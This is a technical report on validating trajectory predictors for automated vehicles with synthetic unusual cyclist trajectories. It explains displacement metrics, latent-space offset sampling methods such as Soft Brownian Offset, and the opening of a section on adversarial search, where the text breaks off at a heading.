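# Testing trajectory-prediction models for automated driving with synthetic unusual trajectories

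## How road users' movements are predicted and how the predictions are tested

Trajectory prediction, also called motion prediction or motion forecasting, means estimating where the people and vehicles around an automated vehicle will be over the next few seconds, based on how they have moved so far. An automated vehicle needs these estimates because braking and steering take time, and a vehicle that responds only to a cyclist's present position will sometimes respond too late. Most current predictors are neural networks that learn from large collections of recorded traffic, and they do worst on behaviour that these collections seldom contain. Rare behaviour takes a long time to collect on the road, so researchers also test predictors on synthetic trajectories, which they produce with a generative model, an optimiser or a simulator, or by altering a recording. Researchers disagree about how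 much these tests prove, and much of the disagreement is about what a predictor outputs and how researchers score it.

### From sensor data to several possible futures

Automated vehicles usually drive in stages. Perception software turns camera, radar and laser measurements into a list of objects with positions and speeds. The predictor takes the recent movements of those objects, often with a map of lanes and crossings, and outputs their likely movements over the next few seconds. A planner then picks a path and a speed for the vehicle, which the field calls the ego vehicle, and a controller carries out the plan. In their survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025) object that existing benchmarks usually test the predictor in isolation. The benchmarks give it clean input, although real perception makes mistakes, and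 ignore whether a planner could use its predictions.

A trajectory is the sequence of one road user's positions over time, often with speed and heading. The observed part is called the history, and the part to be predicted is called the future. In the benchmark that the robotaxi company Waymo runs on its Open Motion Dataset, a predictor gets one second of history and must predict the next eight seconds. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced the dataset, which has more than 100,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from six American cities. Predictions on several earlier datasets covered only three or five seconds. Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues chose eight because they believed that safe, human-like planning requires predicting further ahead.

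One second of a road user's movement is seldom enough to determine what they will do over the next eight seconds. For example, a cyclist who approaches a junction at a steady speed may ride on, turn or stop. Predictors therefore usually give several possible futures, each with a probability or confidence score. This is called multimodal prediction, and in Waymo's benchmark, models predict six futures per road user. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mode-as-Sequence* that learning to predict several futures is difficult because a recording contains only the one that happened. Training commonly compares all of the model's predicted futures with that recording and strongly corrects only the closest one. As a result, the model often predicts nearly identical futures, with confidence scores that barely distinguish them.

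Some studies of cyclists forecast regions instead of separate paths. In *Cyclist Intention Detection*, Zernetsch, Reichert and colleagues (2021) estimated the probability of each of six motion states (waiting, starting, stopping, moving, turning left and turning right), made a forecast for each, and combined the forecasts into a map of where the cyclist would probably be. They judged these regions by their reliability and narrowness. A region that spans the whole junction leaves the planner no route through it, even if the region always contains the cyclist.

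### Displacement error and a cyclist who turns left

The standard scores are distances in metres between predicted and actual positions. If $\hat p_t$ is the predicted position at time step $t$, $p_t$ the actual one, and $T$ the last step, then

$$\mathrm{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat p_t - p_t\rVert, \qquad \mathrm{FDE} = \lVert \hat p_T - p_T\rVert .$$

The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the predicted and actual positions over the whole predicted period, and the final displacement error (FDE) is that distance at the end of the period.

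Suppose a cyclist is riding at 5 m/s and the predictor outputs a straight path at that speed, but the cyclist turns left along a circle of 8 m radius without slowing down. After $t$ seconds the cyclist has ridden $5t$ metres along the circle, or an angle of $5t/8$ radians, and has moved $8\sin(5t/8)$ metres forward and $8(1-\cos(5t/8))$ metres to the left. The distances at half-second steps are as follows.

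| Time | Predicted position | Actual position | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 2.5 m forward | 2.46 m forward, 0.39 m left | 0.39 m |
| 1.0 s | 5.0 m forward | 4.68 m forward, 1.51 m left | 1.55 m |
| 1.5 s | 7.5 m forward | 6.45 m forward, 3.27 m left | 3.43 m |
| 2.0 s | 10.0 m forward | 7.59 m forward, 5.48 m left | 5.98 m |

Half a second into the turn, the prediction is off by less than 0.4 m. After two seconds the error is about 6.0 m (the FDE), and the average error over the four steps is about 2.8 m (the ADE).

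This turn requires no unusual skill. The sideways acceleration is speed squared divided by radius, 25/8 or about 3.1 m/s², which is about a third of gravity. The rider has to lean about 18 degrees, and dry asphalt provides far more grip than the turn needs. Real riders steer into a bend gradually and often brake first, but a circular path is a common simplification. *V2N-Based Comprehensive Safety Framework by Prediction of VRU Movement on Community Roads*, for example, uses circular arcs for a simulated cyclist who turns at junctions at 15 km/h.

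When a predictor gives several futures, the evaluator has to decide which to score. Suppose the predictor gives the straight path a probability of 90% and a left turn on a wider circle of 10 m radius a probability of 10%. The usual scores, minADE and minFDE, use only the one of the K futures that comes closest to what happened. Here minFDE is 1.2 m and minADE about 0.6 m, which look low even though the predictor gave the wrong manoeuvre a probability of 90%. The plain mean of the two final errors is 3.6 m, and the probability-weighted mean is 5.5 m.

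The argument for best-of-K scoring is that the recording shows only one of the futures that could have happened, so a predictor should not be penalised for offering others. *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026) argues against it because nobody on the road knows in advance which future will be closest, so the minimum error rewards lucky samples. That study reports the average error over 20 samples. But the average penalises a straight-on prediction even where going straight was a sensible possibility. A planner has to act on all the futures and their probabilities at once, and neither score captures that well.

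The miss rate is the share of cases in which the final error exceeds a threshold. When a model predicts several futures, the closest one counts. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) sets the threshold at 2 m. By that rule, the straight prediction for the turning cyclist counts as a miss, but the two-future prediction does not. Waymo's benchmark has its own rule for what counts as a match, so its miss rates can be compared only with each other. On Waymo's test set, *TrajFlow* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reached a minADE of 0.57 m, a minFDE of 1.17 m and a miss rate of 11.6% over all kinds of road user.

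Part of every such error comes from measurement noise, because the "actual" positions are also measured. In *An Empirical Bayes Analysis of Object Trajectory Representation Models*, Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2022) estimated this noise at a few centimetres for cyclists in two large datasets. That is negligible compared with a 6 m error, but less so when comparing leading predictors, whose errors differ by centimetres.

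All the scores so far come from open-loop tests, in which the evaluator compares predictions with a fixed trajectory and the cyclist moves the same way whatever the ego vehicle does. In a closed-loop test, the vehicle acts on its predictions in a simulation that responds to it, and the evaluator judges the outcome of the drive. The two kinds of test can disagree, and *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026) concludes from tests of planners that displacement error is not enough on its own to measure safety.

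### Why cyclists are hard to predict

A bicycle moves partly like a car and partly like a pedestrian. Riehl, El-Baklish and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great GATsBi* that it cannot slide sideways, that it reaches fairly high speeds, and that its rider follows and overtakes others much as a driver does. But lane boundaries constrain cyclists far less than they constrain drivers, and riders change direction as suddenly as people on foot. A driver who wants to turn left will normally move into the correct lane, slow down and indicate, while the cyclist in the example may do none of these things.

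Cyclists also signal little. Bicycles typically have no indicator lights, so riders have to raise an arm, and they may not bother. Even a raised arm seldom reaches the predictor, because large driving datasets often reduce a cyclist to a rigid box, as Buettner, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) observe in *BikeActions*. The predictor then has to rely on the cyclist's movement, which reveals a turn late. *Analysis of Cyclists' Turning Intentions at Intersections* (2026) combined a map with position, heading, speed and turning rate, and detected right turns at most 3 seconds before the conflict point, the place where the cyclist could meet another road user. Position became a dependable cue, with more than 80% accuracy, only in the last 2 seconds, so most of an eight-second forecast lies beyond the range of these cues.

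Left turns can be even harder to predict. Oczko, Başaran and Dressler, in *Explainable LSTM-Based Cyclist Intention Prediction at Intersections*, trained a network on smartphone recordings from a Berlin junction. It recognised right turns and straight rides with at least 90% probability 45 m before the centre of the junction, but left turns only 28 m before it. Only 58 of the 680 recorded rides were left turns, and the researchers suspect that this hurt the model. At a junction not used in training, the order reversed, with left turns recognisable at 45 m and straight rides at 20 m. The difficulty of predicting a left turn therefore depends on the junction and the training data.

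Large datasets also contain relatively few examples of some road users, especially cyclists. According to Yao and colleagues, the training part of Argoverse 2, another widely used collection, has about 176,000 vehicle trajectories, 14,000 pedestrian trajectories and 3,000 cyclist trajectories, so cyclists make up less than 2%. In Waymo's dataset, every scene contains a vehicle and 57% contain a pedestrian, but only 16% contain a cyclist, even though the company searched its recordings for interesting encounters, including those between cyclists and vehicles. *Driving, Fast or Slow?* (2026) gives indirect evidence that this scarcity makes predictions worse. It adds a fallback to existing predictors that checks their predictions against traffic rules. Where the fallback was used, predictions improved most for buses, cyclists and pedestrians.

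*Great GATsBi*, a 2025 model that Riehl and colleagues built for bicycles, combines simple physics with a network that weighs the movements of neighbouring riders. They tested it on drone footage of more than 25 volunteers who rode round a circular track, between 6 and 22 at a time. From 4 seconds of history, it reached an ADE of 0.21 m and an FDE of 0.49 m at 2 seconds, and 0.75 m and 2.38 m at 4 seconds. Assuming that each rider kept their current velocity gave an ADE of 0.28 m at 2 seconds and 0.94 m at 4 seconds, so the learned model's average error was a fifth to a quarter lower. The track had no junctions or cars, and the model's inputs were positions along and across the lane, so steady riding round the ring amounted to going straight, and constant velocity was a good guess. For the cyclist who turns left, the same guess gives an ADE ten times as large.

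*IMPACT* (2025), a general predictor, was tested on Waymo's benchmark. For cyclists it had a minADE of 0.68 m, a minFDE of 1.39 m and a miss rate of 16.6%. For vehicles the distances were almost the same, at 0.67 m and 1.37 m, but the miss rate was 11.2%. Waymo's matching rule may explain part of that gap. The figures also fit a simpler explanation, that most cyclists are about as easy to predict as most cars but predictions are badly wrong for a larger minority of them. BeTopNet, another model in the same comparison, missed in 53% of cyclist cases and 37% of vehicle cases when predicting two interacting road users together.

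### What an average conceals

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 cases, the cyclist rides on in 990, with an FDE of 0.5 m, and turns left in the other ten, with an FDE of 6.0 m. The mean FDE is 0.56 m, and a reader can't tell from it that the errors on the turns are large. Reducing the FDE by 5 cm in each ordinary case would lower the mean to 0.51 m, while predicting all ten turns as accurately as the rest would lower it to 0.50 m. Only the second improvement helps cyclists who turn, but a developer who tunes a model to the average has almost no reason to prefer it.

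Researchers address this in several ways. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) measures how often and by how much the error exceeds a set tolerance. *SAIL* (2026) reports the worst 1% to 5% of cases separately. Ettinger and colleagues proposed scoring each type of motion, such as left turns and U-turns, separately and then averaging over the types, so that the many examples of straight driving don't dominate the result.

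Selecting the cases with the largest errors finds those that are hard for one predictor, which are not necessarily rare. *Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation via Scalable Learning* (2026) measured the overlap between hard and rare cases in data for machines that navigate city streets. Of the cases that were hard for its model, 24% were also rare by a separate rarity score. Rare cases were more likely to be hard, at 14% compared with about 5% of all cases.

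A trajectory is rare, or unusual, if few like it occur in recorded traffic. A cyclist weaving about on an empty street is unusual but harmless. Whether a trajectory is dangerous depends on where the other road users are, so even a common movement, such as a swerve round an opening car door, can be fatal. A trajectory is out-of-distribution if it differs markedly from the data a particular predictor was trained on. For a predictor trained only on data from American roads, a cyclist who keeps to the left in London may be out-of-distribution, even though every other cyclist there does the same. Finer classifications of such "corner cases" exist, and they matter for deciding how much of the relevant behaviour a test set covers.

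### Testing with synthetic trajectories, and training with them

Synthetic trajectories can be used to train predictors or to test them. *Generative Active Learning for Long-tail Trajectory Prediction via Controllable Diffusion Model* (2025) uses them for training. Its method finds recorded cases on which the predictor fails, generates variations of them with a diffusion model (a network that turns random noise into data step by step), and trains the predictor on the variations. One measure of extreme errors fell by half, and accuracy on the dataset as a whole held up. Because the predictor is still judged on recorded data, a few implausible synthetic trajectories do little harm as long as it improves.

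Validation, the use this report covers, places stricter demands on synthetic trajectories than training does, because the trajectories are used to judge the predictor. A predictor's failure on a trajectory that no cyclist could or would ride may mean nothing. If the generator never produces left turns, even a perfect score is no evidence of how the predictor handles them. Using the same generator for training and validation can also make the results misleading, because a predictor trained on a generator's output will tend to do well on more of that output, however it performs on the road.

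There are four positions on where the test trajectories should come from. Some researchers would train a generative model on recorded traffic and sample just outside the recorded data, where movements are unfamiliar to the predictor but still plausible. Supporters of adversarial testing would search directly for trajectories that make a given predictor fail, because testers need to find failures. Others would simulate the road user, so that unusual movements arise from a model of how a person rides, walks or drives. A fourth group would accept only recorded rare behaviour, because somebody actually did it.

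## The case for sampling just outside the recorded data

The useful test cases for a trajectory predictor are movements that a real cyclist might make but that the recordings don't contain. A developer would learn little from testing it on another thousand ordinary rides, because it has already learned from many thousands like them, or on random curves, because nobody rides along them. Moller, Botache and colleagues at the University of Kassel proposed a way to produce useful cases in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Generation Using Soft Brownian Offset Sampling and Autoencoders* (2021). They compress each recorded trajectory into a few numbers, choose new numbers a short distance from the recorded ones, and turn the new numbers back into a trajectory.

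A tester who samples just outside the recorded data doesn't have to specify in advance how a strange cyclist behaves, because the recordings supply the pattern of a plausible ride. The method needs no access to the predictor, so the tester can use one set of trajectories to compare predictors from several suppliers. The tester can also increase the distance from the recorded data in small steps to see whether the prediction error grows gradually or jumps. A jump just outside the recorded data would be a warning even if none of the individual trajectories were very interesting.

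The argument depends on Moller and colleagues' inference that the generated samples lie close to the recorded data in the compressed representation and are "therefore realistic and plausible". Whether closeness in that representation makes the samples realistic depends on how the compression works.

### Compressing a trajectory into a few numbers

An autoencoder consists of two neural networks. The encoder turns an input, here a trajectory, into a short list of numbers called a code, and the decoder tries to rebuild the input from the code alone. Training adjusts both networks until the rebuilt trajectory is close to the original. Because the code is far shorter than the trajectory, the networks have to use regularities in the data rather than copy every position. If every cyclist at a junction rode along the same straight line, each at their own constant speed, the speed alone would be enough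 to rebuild each ride. The space of all possible codes is called the latent space.

A plain autoencoder's decoder is trained only on the codes of recorded trajectories. These codes may form scattered clumps, and a code from the empty space between them can decode to nonsense. The variational autoencoder (VAE) reduces this problem. For each trajectory, its encoder outputs a distribution of possible codes, given by a mean and a variance, and the decoder has to rebuild the trajectory from a code drawn at random from that distribution. Nearby codes therefore have to decode to similar trajectories. Training also pulls all these distributions towards one standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean zero and variance one), which leaves fewer gaps.

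Ding, Xu and Zhao (2019), in *CMTS*, derive the quantity that training maximises for a trajectory $x$ with code $z$:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

Here $q(z\mid x)$ is the encoder's cloud, $p(x\mid z)$ is the probability the decoder gives the original trajectory, and $p(z)$ is the standard normal distribution. The first term is high when the decoder rebuilds the trajectory accurately, which the Kassel researchers measure by the mean squared error of the rebuilt positions. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the cloud equals the standard normal distribution and grows as the two differ. In one dimension, a cloud with variance one and mean $m$ has a divergence of $m^2/2$, which is 0.5 for a cloud centred one unit from zero and 4.5 for a cloud centred three units away. Training therefore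 keeps codes near the centre unless accurate rebuilding requires them to be farther out.

Predictors often use an encoder and decoder too. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a review, describes models that encode a road user's past movement and decode that code into future positions, and VAEs that sample several codes to produce several possible futures. The Kassel VAE reconstructs its input segment rather than predicting what comes next, and it generates new segments when its decoder receives a new code.

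The obvious way to get new codes is to draw them at random from the standard normal distribution, but these mostly decode to ordinary rides, because training places ordinary rides where most of the draws fall. Ding and colleagues have some evidence of this from encounters between two vehicles. They used a clustering method that chooses the number of groups itself. It sorted the recorded encounters into about 64 groups and an equally large set from a plain VAE into about 53. With uncertainties of 7 and 8 groups, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the VAE's encounters are less varied. A tester who wants unusual rides has to choose codes outside the recorded region deliberately.

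### Stepping away from the recorded codes

The simplest of the Kassel methods is Gaussian Hyperspheric Offset (GHO). It places new codes on a ring around the centre of the latent space, or on a sphere if the space has more than two dimensions:

$$\gamma(\mu,\sigma) = \mu\,\frac{s}{|s|} + \sigma n .$$

$s$ and $n$ are random vectors from a standard normal distribution. Dividing $s$ by its length gives a vector of length one in a random direction, $\mu$ scales it to the radius the tester wants, and $\sigma n$ adds some scatter.

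The radius has to be large enough to lie outside most of the recorded data. If the recorded codes follow a standard normal distribution in two dimensions, a share $e^{-r^2/2}$ of them lies farther than $r$ from the centre. That is 13.5% beyond a radius of 2, 1.1% beyond 3 and 0.03% beyond 4. A ring at radius 2 would pass through fairly ordinary rides, and a ring at radius 4 would have almost no recorded rides near it.

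Real codes may not form a round cloud. The documentation of the Kassel group's Python package, *Soft Brownian Offset*, illustrates this with points in two interlocking crescents. A ring around both crescents misses the pocket between them, even though points there are also unlike anything recorded.

Hard Brownian Offset (HBO) deals with this by a random walk. The program picks a recorded code at random and takes a step from it in a random direction. The step's length is also random, scaled by a setting called the offset distance, $d^+$. The program keeps taking steps until its position is at least a minimum distance, $d^-$, from every recorded code. The decoder then turns the end point into a trajectory.

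The example in the documentation uses $d^- = 0.35$ and $d^+ = 0.24$. Suppose that, with these settings, there are only three recorded codes, A at (0, 0), B at (0.5, 0) and C at (0.5, 0.5), and the walk starts at B.

| Step | Random move | New position | Nearest recorded code | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | (0.50, 0.00) | B | 0 | go on |
| 1 | (0.05, 0.24) | (0.55, 0.24) | B | 0.25 | go on |
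| 2 | (0.12, 0.24) | (0.67, 0.48) | C | 0.17 | go on |
| 3 | (0.26, 0.12) | (0.93, 0.60) | C | 0.44 | stop |

The second step moves the walk farther from B but closer to C, so the distance to the nearest code falls and the walk continues. The third step ends well beyond the required 0.35 because nothing limits how far the last step overshoots. Smaller steps would end closer to the minimum distance, but the walk would take longer. A hard walk can also stop in a pocket between two groups of codes if the pocket is more than 0.7 wide, because the end point must be at least 0.35 from both sides.

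Every recorded code is equally likely to be the starting point of a walk, so the generated set has the same imbalance as the recordings. If 2% of the codes represent left turns, about 2% of the walks start from left turns, and the rest produce variations on the other recorded trajectories.

Soft Brownian Offset (SBO) allows a walk to stop early. A softness setting between 0 and 1 controls how readily this happens, and a soft walk can therefore end in narrow pockets that a hard walk has to leave. Anyone who wants to reimplement SBO should be careful with the stopping rule. A machine-readable copy of the paper gives

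$$\rho = \left(1+\exp\frac{d^*+d^-}{\sigma d^-\kappa}\right)^{-1},\qquad \kappa = 7,$$

where $d^*$ is the distance to the nearest recorded code and $\sigma$ the softness. In the same copy, the text describes $\rho$ as close to 1 at distance zero, but the formula gives 0.46 there for a softness of 1 and 0.43 for a softness of 0.5. The algorithm, in turn, stops the walk when a random number between 0 and 1 is smaller than $\rho$, so a $\rho$ close to 1 would end nearly every walk right beside its starting point.

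The formula also conflicts with the results. The cyclist experiment used steps of about 0.1 and a softness of 0.5. If each step carried a chance of about 43% of stopping, fewer than one walk in a hundred would last ten steps, and raising the minimum distance from 0.1 to 1 would have had little effect. It had a large effect, so the experiment almost certainly ran on a different rule. One candidate that fits the description is

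$$\rho = \left(1+\exp\frac{\kappa\,(d^*-d^-)}{\sigma d^-}\right)^{-1},$$

with $\rho$ as the chance of walking on. At a softness of 1, this gives 99.9% at a recorded code, 97% halfway to the minimum distance and 80% at four fifths of it. This is a reconstruction, and the package's code should settle the matter for anyone who needs the exact rule. With the softness at zero, as in the table above, the question does not arise.

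### Cyclists at one junction

Moller and colleagues tried SBO on 1,032 trajectories of cyclists' heads, which two fixed cameras had tracked at a research junction. They trained a VAE on 715 of them and kept the other 317 for evaluation and testing. Each input was a 5-second segment sampled at 50 positions per second, which gives 250 ground positions, or 500 coordinates. The encoder had one hidden layer of 50 neurons and reduced the 500 coordinates to two numbers. The decoder had the same layers in reverse.

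They then generated new codes with an offset distance of 0.1, a softness of 0.5 and minimum distances of 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and drew the decoded paths on a top view of the junction. At minimum distances of 0.1 and 0.5, the paths were close to the recorded ones and looked realistic. At 1, they were clearly abnormal and mostly unrealistic, and some crossed a building. The researchers judged the paths by eye and did not report how many at each distance a cyclist could have ridden.

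The result supports the basic idea because a short move in latent space produced paths that look like plausible variations. It also shows that the useful range can be narrow. The VAE's training pulls codes towards a distribution with a spread of about one, so a distance of 1 is fairly small, yet moving that far produced cyclist paths that pass through a wall.

Part of the reason is probably that the network received positions on the ground, so its two numbers had to describe both where a cyclist rode and how. A code outside the recorded region may then decode to an ordinary ride in a place where no one can cycle, such as through a building, or to a strange movement on the normal cycle path. Only the strange movement is much use for testing a predictor. The VAE also had no map. Codes among the recorded ones decode to paths that stay on the road because the recorded cyclists did, but nothing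 keeps the paths there outside the recorded region. A program can easily remove paths that cross a building, but paths that stay on the asphalt and that no one would ride are much harder to filter out.

Distance in latent space also has no fixed meaning in metres. A step of 0.5 might shift the path by half a metre in one region and ten metres in another. This weakens one of the method's attractions, the plot of prediction error against minimum distance, because a tester can't tell what physical distance the horizontal axis represents. Moller and colleagues suggest future work on representations in which distances between codes better match the similarities between the original trajectories. Until then, a tester could measure the distance after decoding, for example as the average gap in metres between a generated path and the nearest recorded one. Neither distance indicates whether a movement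 matters to the vehicle's task, which *Space, Time, and Interaction* (2022) includes in its definition of an unusual trajectory worth testing.

### Sine waves with a known answer

Nobody knows what the missing rides at the junction look like, so Moller and colleagues could not check whether the paths generated in the cyclist study resemble them. They also ran an experiment in which they knew what the unusual samples looked like. They generated 2,000 noisy sine waves with frequencies drawn from a normal distribution and trained a VAE on them. For comparison, they generated another set with frequencies from the tails of that distribution, which represented the unusual waves a good generator should produce. GHO, HBO and SBO then each generated 2,000 samples without information about the tails.

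To measure how far apart two sets of waves were, the researchers compared individual waves by dynamic time warping, which stretches and squeezes one wave along the time axis to find its best match with the other. From these comparisons they calculated the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average change needed to turn one set into the other. They divided all the results by the largest, so the scale runs from 0 to 1.

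| Set of waves | Distance from the normal waves | Distance from the true tail waves |
|---|---|---|
| True tail waves | 0.375 | 0 |
| GHO | 0.818 | 0.976 |
| SBO | 0.835 | 1.000 |
| HBO | 0.761 | 0.948 |

The generated waves lay about twice as far from the normal ones as the truly unusual waves did. Moller and colleagues count this in favour of their methods and call SBO the most promising because its samples were the farthest away. That makes sense for their main purpose, training detectors to recognise unfamiliar input, but the distance suggests that the samples are poorly suited to testing a predictor just outside the recorded data.

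The settings may explain part of the excess. The researchers set the GHO radius to 9, about twice the typical length of a vector drawn from a standard normal distribution in the 20-dimensional latent space ($\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5). Smaller settings would presumably have brought the samples closer.

Smaller settings would not necessarily fix the direction, however, because the generated waves seem to have been unusual in a different way from real tail waves. If they had only gone too far in the same direction, their distance from the tail waves would be roughly the difference between the two groups' distances from the normal waves, which for GHO is 0.818 − 0.375 = 0.44. The measured distance was 0.976. The calculation is rough, because dynamic time warping does not obey the usual rules of geometric distance, but the gap is large. The decoder had learned only from normal waves, and it turned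 unusual codes into unusual waves that were not waves of extreme frequency.

Even so, the generated samples worked well for detection. A detector trained on normal waves and generated ones scored only 1% to 2% lower than a detector trained on normal waves and true tail waves, averaged over 100 runs. The researchers also trained networks on handwritten digits and tested whether they could tell digits from the letters and symbols of another dataset. Without synthetic samples, the area under the curve (the chance that the network rates a random letter as less familiar than a random digit) was 0.969. It rose to 0.991 with samples from HBO, 0.989 with GHO and 0.984 with SBO.

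These results are compatible with the large distances in the table, because a detector only has to learn where normal data ends. Strange samples help it do this even if they don't resemble the strange inputs that turn up later. The decoded digits, for example, did not have to look like letters. Validating a predictor also requires trajectories that a road user might produce, so the detection results are good evidence for using SBO to train detectors, but only weak evidence that its samples are suitable for validating predictors.

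### Finding the edge and staying on the road

Other generators have also struggled to produce examples that are unusual but not absurd. *Dream the Impossible* (2023) generates unfamiliar images with a diffusion model. Adding random noise to the numbers that represent a class of images tended to produce either ordinary members of the class or images far away from it. The paper's full method, DREAM-OOD, did better than adding noise. With thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images, a detector trained with 100,000 DREAM-OOD images wrongly accepted 40% of unfamiliar images, compared with 54% for a detector trained with 300,000 real images from outside the familiar classes. The detector trained with real images had a slightly higher area under the curve, at 91.3% against 90.2%. Synthetic outliers can thus be used instead of real ones to train a detector.

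The pockets between groups of codes are a particular problem for trajectories. *MG-GAN* (2021) studied a neural network that turns random codes into possible pedestrian paths. As the code moved gradually from one region of the latent space to another, the network produced paths unlike any in the data. The paper's remedy was to use several generators, each restricted to one kind of movement, so that nothing lies in between. A predictor should avoid such paths, but it is less clear whether a tester should. Between a cyclist who rides straight on and the turning cyclist of the worked example, there may be a path that bends left by 30 degrees and runs into the corner of a building, or a path of someone who starts to turn and changes their mind. SBO can produce either path and cannot distinguish between them.

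Leaving out the decoder avoids its mistakes. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) describes VOS, a method that fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class in the second-to-last layer of an image recognition network and samples points from the distribution's low-probability edge. The network then trains on these points directly, without turning them into images. This takes less computation and avoids implausible pictures, but it doesn't help validate a predictor, because a tester needs an actual future path to compare with the prediction and a point inside a network does not provide one.

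Ding and colleagues chose to give the decoder more information. Their system, the Conditional Multiple Trajectory Synthesizer (CMTS), encodes a safe encounter between two vehicles and an artificial collision, and mixes the two codes in a proportion $\lambda$:

$$z_f = \lambda z_{\text{safe}} + (1-\lambda) z_{\text{collision}} .$$

A mixed code should decode to a near miss. Mixing two codes directly would also blend the roads where the two encounters took place, so CMTS first replaces each code's mean and spread with values that another network computes from an image of the road map. There is no recorded trajectory to compare with the one decoded from a mixed code, so during training CMTS encodes the decoded trajectory again and penalises any difference from the mixed code.

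Both ideas would suit the Kassel method. A map could keep paths out of buildings, and the second encoding offers a check that takes little compute. If encoding the generated trajectory does not give roughly the code that produced it, the decoder has probably generated something the code does not represent. CMTS increased the variety of the data. The recorded and generated encounters together fell into about 127 groups, compared with 64 for the recorded encounters alone. Ding and colleagues also found that three predictors made better predictions with the enlarged dataset than with the original. This result concerns training rather than testing, and the researchers had to create collisions before they could generate the near misses.

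Mirkhani, Khamidehi and Rezaee (2024), in *Augmenting Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios while Preserving Similarity to Expert Trajectories*, use an autoencoder's latent space only to group similar trajectories. The autoencoder takes 3-second segments of a car's speed, acceleration, heading and rate of turn. It receives no positions, so its codes describe how the car moved but not where. To make a new trajectory, they pick two from the same group, then rotate and scale the shape of one until it joins the start and end points of the other. They use only pairs with similar positions and speeds, and they reject any new trajectory in which the car would hit another road user.

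They used the accepted trajectories to train a planner, which they then tested in simulation against replayed recordings of other road users. In the hardest motorway scenarios, the planner's success rate rose from 23% to 31%, and at urban junctions it rose from 55% to 61%. Rebalancing the groups, a common alternative, cut the motorway rate to 12%. The checks evidently produce useful training data, but they also keep the new trajectories close to recorded ones, so the method yields new combinations of known manoeuvres and few out-of-distribution trajectories. A tester who used it would get more realistic but less novel trajectories.

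*Beyond Empirical Support* (2026), the newest proposal, tries to control both. It introduces Sinkhorn Boundary Outlier Generation, which looks for regions of the latent space that the recorded data supports only weakly. The method measures support with optimal transport, the same branch of mathematics as the Wasserstein distance above. It accepts a code from such a region only if the code meets conditions on meaning and decoding, so that the sample still belongs to its class. The method worked on time series and images, and the paper names weak representations and limited decoders as the main threats to sample quality. Both could affect a model that compresses 500 numbers into two and was trained on 715 rides.

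The Kassel software has changed little since the study. piwheels, a site that distributes Python packages, lists version 1.1.0 of *sbo* as the latest release. It dates from August 2021, two months after the paper appeared at a conference workshop.

### Running a predictor on the generated cyclists

Moller and colleagues offer their generated cyclist trajectories as material for validating predictors, but they did not run a predictor on any of them. Their study therefore does not show whether the trajectories are difficult to predict or merely unusual.

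To find out, a tester would first have to split each 5-second segment into, say, 2 seconds of history and 3 seconds of future. Waymo's benchmark format would require 9-second segments and a newly trained VAE. The tester would also need to convert head positions into the positions that predictors expect, usually the centre of a box around the bicycle and rider. The conversion matters most in turns. If a cyclist leans 18 degrees, as in the earlier example, a head 1.7 m above the road is about half a metre to the inside of the wheels.

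Small irregularities in the decoded path could also spoil the test. At 50 positions per second, an error of 1 cm between two neighbouring points changes the apparent speed by 0.5 m/s and can change the apparent acceleration by 25 m/s², more than twice the acceleration of gravity. Such a jitter hardly changes the VAE's squared error on positions. A predictor that uses speed as an input might fail because of the jitter, and the tester would wrongly blame the unusual manoeuvre. Smoothing the path and checking speeds and accelerations against what a rider can do would remove most of this problem.

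As a baseline, the tester should measure the predictor's error on the 317 recorded trajectories that were not used to train the VAE. The tester should then encode and decode those trajectories and measure the error again, because the generated trajectories have also passed through the decoder. Any increase in error between these two measurements is due to the VAE, and only the further increase on the generated trajectories is due to their being unusual. Predictors that use a map would need one of the junction, and the tester would have to decide which other road users to include, because the VAE generates only the cyclist's trajectory.

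Even a carefully built test would not show whether the generated rides resemble the unusual rides that people actually make. The sine-wave experiment suggests checking this by hiding some real unusual cases from the generator. For example, a researcher could train the VAE on the Berlin recordings that Oczko, Başaran and Dressler used, leaving out the 58 left turns, then generate samples at several distances and count how many of the hidden turns have a generated ride close by. The researcher could also rank several predictors twice, by their errors on the generated rides and by their errors on the hidden turns. If the two rankings agreed, a tester would have good reason to trust generated rides at junctions with no recorded left turns. If the samples missed the left turns as the generated waves missed the tails, they would still be unfamiliar to the predictor, but a good score on them would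 be weak evidence that it handles left turns well.

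## The case for searching out the predictor's failures

Soft Brownian Offset generates trajectories without running the predictor, so it finds the predictor's weak points only by chance. If a predictor fails badly on one in every 1,000 of the unusual trajectories that such a method can produce, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none of those failures. Adversarial testing instead starts from a recorded trajectory, changes it slightly, runs the predictor, and keeps changing the trajectory in whichever direction makes the prediction worse. The result is an adversarial trajectory for that particular predictor.

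The advantage of searching over random testing grows with the number of values a tester can change. A history of four positions has eight coordinates. If each affects the prediction equally, random changes of up to 1 m partly cancel out. Their typical combined effect is about a fifth of the effect when all eight change by 1 m and push the prediction the same way. For a history of 15 positions, it is about a tenth. Random testing can therefore badly underestimate how far a small change can move a prediction.

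Searching near a recording also avoids a weakness of generative models. In *AdvDO*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) point out that driving datasets contain almost only safe driving, so a model trained on them has few examples of rare cases to learn from. Their example is STRIVE, which generated cars driving on the wrong side of the road when it searched a traffic model's latent space for near-collisions. A trajectory that stays within a metre of a recorded one is unlikely to have this problem.

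### How a search changes a trajectory

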